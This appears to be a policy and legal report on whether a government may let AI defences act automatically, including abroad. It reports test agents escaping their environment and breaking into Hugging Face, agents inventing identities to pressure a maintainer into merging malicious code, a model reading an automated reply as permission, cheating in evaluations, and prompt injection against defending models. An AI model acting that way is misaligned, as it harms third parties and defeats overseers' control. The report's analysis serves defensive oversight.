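The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, completed the attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, averaging 22 steps per attempt.

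A newer version soon succeeded in six of ten attempts, AISI reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also completed AISI's other test network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so it is the closer parallel to an attack on a power grid.

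These results are good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack without help, but they don't show how quickly. Both posts measure progress in steps and tokens (the small units of text a model processes), not minutes, and the 20 hours are the human expert's time.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A doubling does not halve the time a defender has, because length is measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

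Neither network had active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), of the think tank Carnegie Europe, write in *When AI Agents Attack* that Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened, actively defended environment. But in its April post, AISI said only that it could not tell whether the model would be able to attack a well-defended system, because the test networks lacked defenders.

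In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign with real victims. It believed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) did 80–90% of the work, according to the summary by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). Both figures come from the vendor of the misused product, and neither measures how long any intrusion took.

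The model also slowed the attackers down. It regularly reported access it did not have, so people had to check its findings, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a security company that sells attack simulations. Defenders should not count on this delay continuing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think false findings are rapidly becoming less of a problem, and point out that the software project Curl now receives more reports of genuine flaws than before AI tools existed.

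Security vendors publish figures on how fast attacks move. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays a claim by the security company Sysdig that an AI agent led an intrusion on 10 May 2026 and stole a database less than an hour after getting in. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Palo Alto Networks that the fastest quarter of attacks stole data four times as quickly as a year earlier. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and both figures describe unusually fast cases. A cautious defender can still treat them as a warning that an hour may be too long to wait for a person to decide.

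### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It began while OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them solve the test.

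The dates below come from OpenAI, and the clock times from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a second-hand summary of the victim's reconstruction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to scanning inside its research network; staff investigate and let the test continue |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
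| 11 July, 19:53 UTC | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 11 July, 22:43 UTC | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which AI model was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
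| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and begins containment |

OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to get from one server process to administrative access across several groups of servers. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face*, another second-hand summary, gives 4 hours 53 minutes from the first foothold to full control of a machine. On either figure, a person alerted early would have had time to approve isolating the affected servers.

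The delay was in detecting the attack. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of it, but the company did not connect them or raise their priority in time. The intrusion also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a severe alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Understanding the attack also took time. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to submit. It then ran a freely available model on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A ministry can decide faster if it chooses and tests such a model before an attack.

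People would still have been too slow to approve each defensive step separately, though an official could have approved one broad disconnection. On the busiest day, Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions by the attacking agents, or about one every 11 seconds. Most actions in the whole attack failed (Fortune, 2026), but the agents quickly tried something else. When defenders closed one path, the agents rebuilt their access by another, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

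Finding the source took much longer than gaining control of the servers. OpenAI identified its agents as the source nine days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face, and only after the two companies compared stolen credentials. This was only technical attribution, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a state was responsible.

AISI had an incident of its own later that month, when agents it was testing tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the activity began on 25 July but raised no alarm until the morning of 28 July, up to three days later. Staff began reviewing the case within minutes of the alarm, and within an hour they had decided how to respond, stopped every run and isolated the machines.

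AISI was switching off its own machines, so no official had to consider another state's rights. Two incidents are also a small sample, and neither involved a hostile state trying to cause damage. But in both, the organisation would have gained far more from an earlier alarm than from removing the person who approved the response.

### A worked example

Suppose an intruder enters the company network of a power grid and needs 20 minutes to reach the grid's control system. The defending software detects the intrusion after two minutes. Approving a response takes 30 minutes, and carrying it out takes one.

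| | Without automatic isolation | With automatic isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to decide | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time to act | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total response | 33 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Intruder reaches the control system after | 20 minutes | 242 minutes |
| Longest time an official could take to decide | 17 minutes | 239 minutes |

Without isolation, the response comes 13 minutes too late. Now suppose the software is allowed to isolate one network segment by itself and does so as soon as it detects the intruder. The intruder then needs four hours to find another route. The official can use almost all of that time to decide on any step abroad, such as shutting down the server the intruder is working from.

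In those four hours, analysts can check where the server is and who else uses it. Someone can phone the hosting company, and if there is evidence that another government is responsible, the foreign ministry can call on it to stop the attack. The delay may also remove the legal case for acting abroad, because the plea of necessity fails if engineers can remove the intruder in time.

The four-hour figure is the most important in the example and the least certain. An intruder who already has a password for another segment may need only 25 minutes, which would again make the 33-minute response too slow. The ministry can check the figure by having its testers continue their attack after isolation. If they get through quickly, it can prepare another automatic step inside the country, such as disconnecting the control system completely while engineers run the grid by hand.

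### Whether the fastest actions are mostly at home

The example suggests that the most urgent actions are mostly inside the defender's own network, partly because the defender controls the equipment there and can cut the intruder's path directly. Shutting down a server abroad may also stop the attack, but the attacker can often move to another.

The Hugging Face case supports this. According to noze, the agents ran no server of their own and sent their commands through public services, including more than a hundred single-use addresses. An automatic hack-back would have hit those services or their customers, and the agents would have kept running at OpenAI. The recorded activity ended when Hugging Face cut access to its own network.

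In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) also take their most urgent example from the defender's own equipment. A system may have to isolate a compromised electrical substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, but approval takes minutes or longer. They call this difference a "governance latency gap". The example is stylised, and they acknowledge that operators typically do not let such software control physical switches without human authorisation.

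In their example, the fastest action is still one taken at home, but isolating a substation may disturb the supply in a neighbouring country because electricity grids connect across borders. Grid operators can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which connections either side may cut and how it will warn the other.

Some attacks are hard to stop from inside the defended network. A flood of traffic, for example, can fill the ministry's internet connection before reaching any equipment the ministry controls. The ministry's internet provider can usually filter the traffic upstream, and the two can arrange this in advance. Attacking the sending machines would do less good, since they are often thousands of infected computers belonging to strangers in many countries.

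An attacker could also write malware that destroys a machine's data if it loses contact with a foreign control server. Isolating the machine would then cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Engineers may be able to switch the machine off instead, or restore it from a backup. If they can do neither, the only effective option may be to act on the foreign server, and the software would need to identify this kind of malware before isolating anything.

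Stolen files are a weaker exception. Once they have left the network, the ministry could delete them only by acting abroad. The thief can copy them again within seconds, so the ministry probably loses little if an official takes a day to decide.

The case for this exception is strongest in war. In the example where a military unit and a hospital share a server, drones may reach the radars within minutes, and blocking may fail. The commander might then have less time than the decision needs. The same could happen in peacetime if an attacker were destroying the grid from a foreign server and every measure at home had failed.

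In such cases the claim about speed no longer holds, but the software must still be limited to domestic measures unless officials have made the legal judgement in advance.

### Whether approval in seconds is real control

When the margin is short, a ministry may want to keep a person in the loop by giving an official ten seconds to press a button. This formally satisfies the time test, but the official has to rely on an alert, a summary and a recommended response that all come from the same system.

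People tend to follow automated advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

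Experience may not solve the problem. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Neither work concerned officials approving cyber operations, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain. But an official with ten seconds to decide has little chance to consult anything that might contradict the system.

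Alert overload makes this worse. Analysts who receive thousands of warnings cannot examine each one, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to add to the overload by attacking many targets at once. They recommend using AI to filter and rank the alerts. Hugging Face discovered its intrusion through such a filter. But the official then sees only the evidence that software has selected, which increases the risk of automation bias.

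More time does not guarantee a better decision either. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and correctly traced it to a cyber test, but they advised that the test could continue. Activity that would otherwise have looked alarming seemed normal in a cyber test. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Human review worked better in AISI's incident. An agent created false identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept its malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The maintainer could read the code and was free to reject it. An official who sees only a risk score and a countdown has much less information on which to base a decision.

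Approval is real control only if the official has information, time to use it and a practical chance to refuse. McFarland requires much the same for attacks in armed conflict. Ten seconds may be enough to check one fact the official already knows, such as that engineers are doing maintenance that explains the alarm, so a quick approval could be useful before the system isolates a segment of the defender's own network. Ten seconds is not enough to find out who controls a foreign server or whether a clinic depends on it.

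The ministry can test its approvers by including requests in its drills that they should refuse. For example, the system might recommend shutting down a server that belongs to a hospital, which officials could find out by opening the case file with one click. If they approve nearly every such request, the approval step delays the action without adding human judgement, and the ministry should treat the action as automatic when deciding whether to permit it.

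## Estimating how often the system will act on a mistake

If a system acts without a real human decision, the ministry needs to know how often it will act wrongly. Suppliers tend to offer a single figure, such as "99% accurate", which usually measures how well the product recognises attacks. But the system can recognise an attack correctly and still shut down a server that belongs to the wrong country.

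### Four errors and how to test for them

A response can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| Error | Example | How to test for it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing an attack that is not there | The system takes a nightly backup for theft | Run the system on live traffic for months with its responses switched off, and have analysts check each response it would have made | Rare events, such as an office move |
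| Blaming the wrong party | Criminals rent a server in state B, and the system names B's government | Hold exercises in which testers know the true source and plant false clues | Tricks the testers did not think of |
| Misjudging the legal category | The system classes spying as an armed attack | Give it written cases that lawyers have already classified, then change one fact at a time | Cases on which governments disagree |
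| Causing wider effects than planned | Stopping one process also stops a clinic's bookings | Try the command on copies of typical servers, then on a few of the ministry's own machines | Whatever else an unfamiliar server runs |

An automatic block at the ministry's own boundary can usually go wrong only by mistaking harmless traffic for an attack or by cutting off more users than intended. A shutdown abroad that the ministry defends as a countermeasure is open to all four errors. Suppose the alarm is real 91% of the time. When the alarm is real, the system names the right party 90% of the time. When both are right, it gets the legal category right 95% of the time, and when all three are right, the effects stay within the plan 90% of the time. Multiplying these gives 70%, so about three shutdowns in ten would be wrong in some respect, even though each step goes right at least 90% of the time.

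Before testing the system's legal classifications, the ministry should have several lawyers classify the same cases separately. If they split three to two on whether an operation was a use of force, there is no agreed answer to test the system against, and the system should pass such cases to a person. Little published evidence exists on how well AI classifies cyber operations under international law, so a ministry that wants to rely on AI for this would have to produce that evidence itself.

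### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the ministry's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are hostile. The detector catches 99% of hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones.

*True alarms a day: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9*

*False alarms a day: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000*

Only about 1% of the alarms are real, even though the detector misjudges one harmless event in a thousand. This is mainly because attacks are so rare, and overlooking that rarity is known as the base-rate fallacy. Even a detector that caught every hostile event would hardly change the percentage, because it would add one true alarm every ten days and the thousand false ones would remain.

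A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. Suppose the first check examines network traffic, and the second examines what a program is doing on the machine. Suppose also that the second check confirms 99% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. That leaves 9.8 true alarms and one false alarm a day, so about 91% of the confirmed alarms are real.

This works only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 false alarms come from a maintenance tool that both checks mistake for malware. The second check confirms all 100, plus about one of the other 900. The ministry now has 101 false alarms and 9.8 true ones, so the share of confirmed alarms that are real falls to about 9%. The ministry therefore gains more from finding out what the two checks have in common than from making either one slightly more accurate.

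One false alarm a day may be tolerable if the system only cuts a connection for a minute, but if it shuts down a foreign server each time, it does so wrongly 365 times a year. A government that would accept one such mistake in ten years needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 3.65 billion events. A rate that low is very hard to establish by testing. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in *n* takes about 3*n* trials without an error. The test would therefore need about 11 billion harmless events, or thirty years of the ministry's traffic.

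The ministry can do better by giving the system fewer chances to make the mistake. If the system may act abroad only when several grid controllers are failing at once and blocking has not helped, very few harmless events can trigger it.

### Forged evidence

An attacker can also cause these errors deliberately. Suppose a criminal wants to knock a hospital in state C off the internet. He breaks into the hospital's server and uses it to send the ministry traffic that matches a known attack. If the second check looks for a particular piece of malware on the ministry's machines, he plants that too. Both checks confirm the alarm, and the ministry's system disables the hospital's server. The 91% figure doesn't apply to this alarm, because it depends on the two checks rarely going wrong together, and here the attacker has caused both to go wrong.

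A second check protects against deception only if it relies on something the attacker cannot reach. For example, an engineer can look at the physical controller, the hosting company can say who rents the server, and an intelligence service may have a source inside the group responsible. Most such checks need people and take longer than a second.

An attacker can also disguise a real attack as someone else's work, which is called a false flag. In February 2018, malware disrupted the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. Its makers had planted technical features that pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group, and researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that these were forged. In 2020 the United States charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

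AI may make such imitation much easier. Analysts often identify a group by its habits, such as the tools it prefers and the order in which it uses them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the published profiles of five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and had them attack simulated networks as those groups would. In the ten runs where the agents took over the network, 55–80% of the techniques they used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating.

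The paper concludes that analysts could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. The percentages support this less than they seem to, because they measure how closely the agents match a group's profile, not whether anyone would be deceived. Many groups also share the same tools, so a technique that matches one profile may match several. But the experiment shows that a match with a known group's habits is weak evidence of who is attacking, even though it is the evidence software can detect most easily.

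AI does not seem to attribute attacks reliably either. Balassone and colleagues cite an earlier test by Mezzi and others, in which language models attributed attacks inconsistently and with too much confidence, particularly when they had few labelled examples. Overconfidence is a serious fault here because a ministry might let the system act only when its stated confidence is above some threshold. If the system reports 95% confidence when it is right 60% of the time, a 90% threshold would still let it act on those attributions, 40% of which would be wrong.

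### What automated defenders have achieved

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute, notes that the programs in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge handled only certain file formats and classes of flaw. Their methods, it adds, did not carry over to the varied software and networks outside the contest.

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. In the final, in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of the inserted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted. This is strong evidence that automated patching can work on a state's own software, where engineers can test each repair before installing it. The contest provides little evidence about automatic responses to attacks, because the systems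 did not have to decide whether an attack was under way or who was behind it.

In a test closer to the ministry's problem, *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) had four AI models handle 40 simulated intrusions each. The models could read logs, alerts and emails, and could isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Meanwhile, the attacker moved from a deceptive email to a stolen password, then to other machines and finally to the data. When the models acted, they always identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well.

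| Model | Incidents in which it acted, out of 40 | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Share of the incidents in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |

Barnes reports wrong actions as a share of all 40 incidents, which makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 look the most careful, at 45%. Much of that advantage disappears in the last column, because it came largely from the model doing nothing in 15 incidents. The four models looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38–54% of their actions.

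Every simulated incident contained an attack, so these error rates do not measure how often a model would act when there is no attack, and they cannot be used in the base-rate calculation. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Training may help too, although Barnes's first attempt, on a small model, produced no clear improvement. The result is still a reason for caution about suppliers' claims, because a model that finds the intruder every time can also wrongly isolate the payroll server.

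The test also included a kind of deception that fixed-rule software does not face. A language model reads instructions and evidence as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email or log that the defending model has to examine. Crude attempts rarely worked, but instructions worded to fit the situation succeeded 15–25% of the time. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers defeated 12 published protections against such instructions, with success rates above 90% against most of them. An attacker who can do this can write the address of the hospital's server into a file for the defence to read, without having to forge any traffic.

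The imitation experiment by Balassone and colleagues also tested defenders. In every run, an AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attacker arrived. The attackers won all ten runs on a simulated company network, taking over between two and twelve machines each time. On a simulated military network, the defenders won or drew all ten runs.

The military result looks encouraging, but it may be due more to the network than to the defender. In the team's earlier work, an attacker facing no defender needed about 48 hours to take over the whole military network, compared with four hours for the company network. The new runs lasted about six hours. The paper argues that longer runs would not have changed the result because the attackers had run out of promising routes, but all 20 runs had a defender, so there is no undefended run to compare them with. Several of the researchers also work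 for the company that makes one of the two defending models.

In eight of the ten company runs, the attackers took over the defender's management tool and used it to send commands to other machines. A system that can isolate every machine in the ministry gives the same power to anyone who captures it. If it can also disable servers abroad, an intruder could use it to attack a third country from the ministry's computers.

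Some defenders learn by trial and error in simulations, which also tend to assume complete information about the network, according to Dotterrer and colleagues, while real defenders see only part of it, often late. A program trained on a network of one size may also need retraining for another. Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, described the NATO group's design for an agent to protect military equipment, and had already listed testing at the scale of real networks among the unsolved problems. The group expected at least 10 to 15 years to pass before armed forces used such agents daily.

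### What tests of attackers show about defenders

Much of the recent evidence on AI in cyber operations comes from tests of attack. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

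Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network's machines ran endpoint protection, software that looks for and stops malicious programs. The attacking AI models got past it each time, so a ministry should not assume that such software will stop an attack on its own. But no person or AI agent was watching the alerts or responding to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into.

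Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He was right, and the results are also no evidence that an AI defender would have stopped the attack.

Skill in attack does not transfer straightforwardly to defence, because mistakes harm a defender more than an attacker. At Hugging Face, the attacking agents gained control of the servers even though most of their actions failed. An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, whereas a defensive system that tried a thousand responses and got one right would have shut down much of its own network, and perhaps some of its neighbours'. The ministry can therefore use a model's success rate in attack to judge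 how urgently it needs good defence, but not to decide whether to trust the same model with a defender's powers.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent may also do things that nobody authorised. In a test of 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. In the most serious incident, in July 2026, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public project.

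| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

For Mythos 5 this comes to about one run in five, but the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often a single agent would stray. A ministry that tests agents one at a time would also miss what they do when they can leave each other messages.

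AISI gives several reasons why the agents strayed. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also strayed in runs where they had what they needed. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had specifically told them not to use it against real people. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. These lists apparently gave the agents too little guidance about everything else.

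In September, AISI reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of the same kind of situation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The article doesn't give the number of runs, so the precision of these rates is hard to judge. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked others.

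Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably came from a machine. A ministry that relies on an agent to ask before acting abroad should therefore not let the agent interpret the answer. A separate program should hold the command until a named officer has signed it, and treat silence or a vague reply as a refusal.

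OpenAI's results differ from AISI's. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra tended to break safety and security rules less than GPT-5.6 Sol did across the company's alignment tests. Both findings may be correct, because the two organisations tested different situations and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to acknowledge that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A ministry should therefore give little weight to a general score for obedience, and test the agent with the permissions and tools it will actually have.

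An agent can also exceed its scope because it has wrong information about where it is. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the company had told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. A defending agent with an outdated map of the ministry's network could make the same kind of mistake, for example by repairing a machine that the ministry sold to a foreign company last year.

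In all these tests, the agents had orders to attack and ran without their usual safeguards, so their rates cannot be applied to a defending agent. But a defending agent also has a goal and may find shortcuts to it. For example, an agent scored on reducing the number of alerts might switch off the sensor. In July 2026, AISI's *Blog* reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits. For the ministry, this means enforcing the limit with equipment the agent cannot control. If the agent's machine has no route to foreign addresses, the agent cannot disable a foreign server, however it interprets its instructions.

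### Two failures by defenders

Defenders have also caused widespread damage without any AI agent. In June 2014, Microsoft told an American court that criminals were using No-IP, a company that provides internet names for computers whose addresses keep changing, to control two families of malware. The court gave Microsoft control of more than twenty of No-IP's domains without first hearing from No-IP. Microsoft planned to block only the names the criminals used, but many legitimate customers, millions by No-IP's estimate, also lost their connections. Microsoft acknowledged a technical error and returned the domains within days. In a later settlement, it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved with the malware.

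Microsoft was right that criminals were using the service, but it misjudged how its action would affect everyone else. A judge had considered the case beforehand and could assess the legal claim, but was in no position to know whether Microsoft's servers would cope with the traffic. An official who approves a shutdown abroad would depend on the engineers' forecast in the same way. No-IP also said that it would have helped Microsoft if asked, which is a reason to contact a service's operator before acting against the service.

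The other failure began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to help its software recognise attacks. The update contained an error that made Windows crash, and a fault in the company's automatic checks had let it through. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

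CrowdStrike's software was running inside networks whose owners had installed it, so even passive defence can fail on a very large scale. An average error rate does not show this danger. Even if only one update in several thousand is bad, every machine that receives it fails at the same moment, including the backups meant to take over. CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group and waited an hour, it would probably have caught the fault. The ministry can limit its own automatic responses in a similar way, by letting the system isolate a handful of machines at a time and requiring an analyst's approval for more.

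### How two automated defences could provoke each other

A mistaken response can also set off another state's defence. Suppose states A and B both run systems that may act abroad, and a criminal attacks A through a server in B. A's system breaks into the server to trace the criminal. B's system detects an intrusion from a government address in A, classes it as a state attack, and disables the machine it came from. A's system records this as an attack by B on a government machine, which seems to confirm that B was behind the first attack, and disables a larger part of B's network. The conflict escalates even though neither government wanted one and both systems followed their rules.

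The exchange can grow even if every response is roughly proportionate to the last. Suppose each side does 20% more damage than it has just suffered, which is roughly the excess Margulies would allow a victim. The tenth response then does about six times the damage of the original attack, and the twentieth about 38 times. If each system takes a second to respond, the twentieth response comes after 20 seconds.

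Something similar happened in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set prices based on each other's. One always charged slightly less than its rival, and the other charged about 27% more. The price of a textbook on fly biology rose to more than $23 million before anyone noticed. Each rule was sensible on its own, and a price cap in either program would have stopped the rise.

There is much less evidence for cyber defence. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that cyberspace is especially prone to rapid acceleration by AI because networks are interconnected, operations are fast and much of the work can be automated. They add that tools built for defence also help attackers. These are good reasons for concern, but their paper is a research agenda that four specialists at a US military institute based on the literature and their own discussions, not on experiments. Wilson and Donnelly,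 in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, list rapid escalation and accidental conflict among the risks, but also write that fully autonomous warfare between AI systems is not currently possible.

An automated defence could plausibly start a fight by mistake, and the mechanism is simple, but nobody can yet say how likely this is because existing experiments have not tested it. The programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge attacked each other because the rules required them to, so none of them could start a fight by mistake. In the runs by Balassone and colleagues, AI attackers and defenders reacted to each other live, but the defenders worked only inside their own network.

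The exchange in the example continues only if both systems act abroad and treat a defensive step as an attack. If A's system only blocks traffic from B, B's system may block A's in return, and the exchange ends there because neither has anything left to block. Users lose a connection until the two governments talk. A state that allows its system to act abroad can limit it to one response per incident and require an official to authorise the next. In the example, A's system would then have stopped after its trace, and an official would have had to decide whether B had really attacked.

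Governments could test how often automated defences act on a mistake. Two teams could connect their systems to a simulated network, send each system a forged attack that appears to come from the other, and count the responses before either system stops.

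## What the state answers for when the system acts unlawfully

If two automated defences provoked each other, both governments would have claims to answer, and neither could blame its software. Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility treats the conduct of ministries, armies, courts and town councils as acts of the state, whatever the rank of the official. If a town council's system disables a foreign server, the state answers for it, even if its constitution gives the national government no power over the council.

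*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a state organ fields a system, the resulting act is the state's, whether a person or a program carried it out. Schmitt adds that attribution does not depend on whether the unit running the software foresaw what it would do. Foresight can matter only later, in deciding whether the act broke a rule.

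Under Article 7, a state also answers for organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Running the system is the ministry's own conduct, so the ministry cannot avoid responsibility by showing that the system went beyond its permitted scope, as some of the agents in AISI's tests did.

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty wording that would weaken this rule. A state could avoid responsibility by proving that its system had scored above a set threshold for human control and had then acted outside its programmed limits. That would give states a defence they now lack when their software does something nobody approved. The scoring system is also a weak basis for this defence, because the paper describes its weights and thresholds as illustrative.

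### Contractors and private defences

Many governments hire companies to run part of their defences. If a contractor's staff operate the ministry's system under the ministry's rules, the ministry is still running it, and Article 4 probably covers the result. Article 5 covers a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as one with a statutory power to order internet providers to block addresses. If that company exceeds its power while acting in its official role, the state still answers for what it does.

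Article 8 covers private parties that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the ministry tells a security company to shut down a server in state B, the shutdown is an act of the ministry's state. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the operation in question, so general support is not enough. Nayak and colleagues note that this test is demanding, and that a state might fail to meet it even if it finances and equips a group and selects its targets.

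Whether a state is responsible for software that exceeds its instructions can depend on who runs it. Suppose the ministry tells a company to trace an intruder using only the ministry's logs, and the company's software breaks into a server abroad. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally assume the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. The state could therefore argue that the break-in was not its act, an argument it would not have if its own security centre had run the software.

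A bank that buys hack-back software on its own initiative acts for itself. Its government becomes responsible for a hack-back only by acknowledging and adopting it, for instance by announcing that the bank was carrying out national policy. But the government may breach a separate duty by letting the bank attack computers abroad.

### What a mistake changes

A state takes a countermeasure at its own risk, so it has no excuse if it blames the wrong government. Schmitt reports that most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted this, partly because they did not want countermeasures to proliferate. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake because they thought states must be able to defend themselves. Schmitt agrees with the majority, for the same reason that he would make a defender pay for unexpected damage in a third state.

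The effect of a mistake in self-defence is less certain. The manual's experts would excuse a state that reasonably but wrongly believed it had to use force, because failing to answer a real armed attack could be disastrous. The International Court of Justice seemed to take the opposite view in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case about American attacks on Iranian oil installations. It called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and made the United States prove that Iran had attacked it, without asking whether the United States had reasonably believed so.

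State practice is ambiguous. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States claimed self-defence. In 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but did not accept liability, so the payment is poor evidence of what the law required.

The law is more lenient during armed conflict. Schmitt cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who notes that an honest and reasonable mistake of fact can clear a state under humanitarian law and human rights law. Software has no beliefs, so a court would have to ask whether officials acted reasonably in relying on it. If their own tests had shown that the system blames the wrong party one time in ten, they would struggle to justify letting it strike without a further check.

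A state cannot excuse an unlawful use of force by claiming that it misunderstood the law. It is therefore still responsible if officials set the software's threshold for an armed attack too low and the system responds to a lesser intrusion with force. Governments disagree about where that threshold lies, so a state that lets the system use force in borderline cases risks acting unlawfully each time the system does so.

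### Whether a malfunction is force majeure

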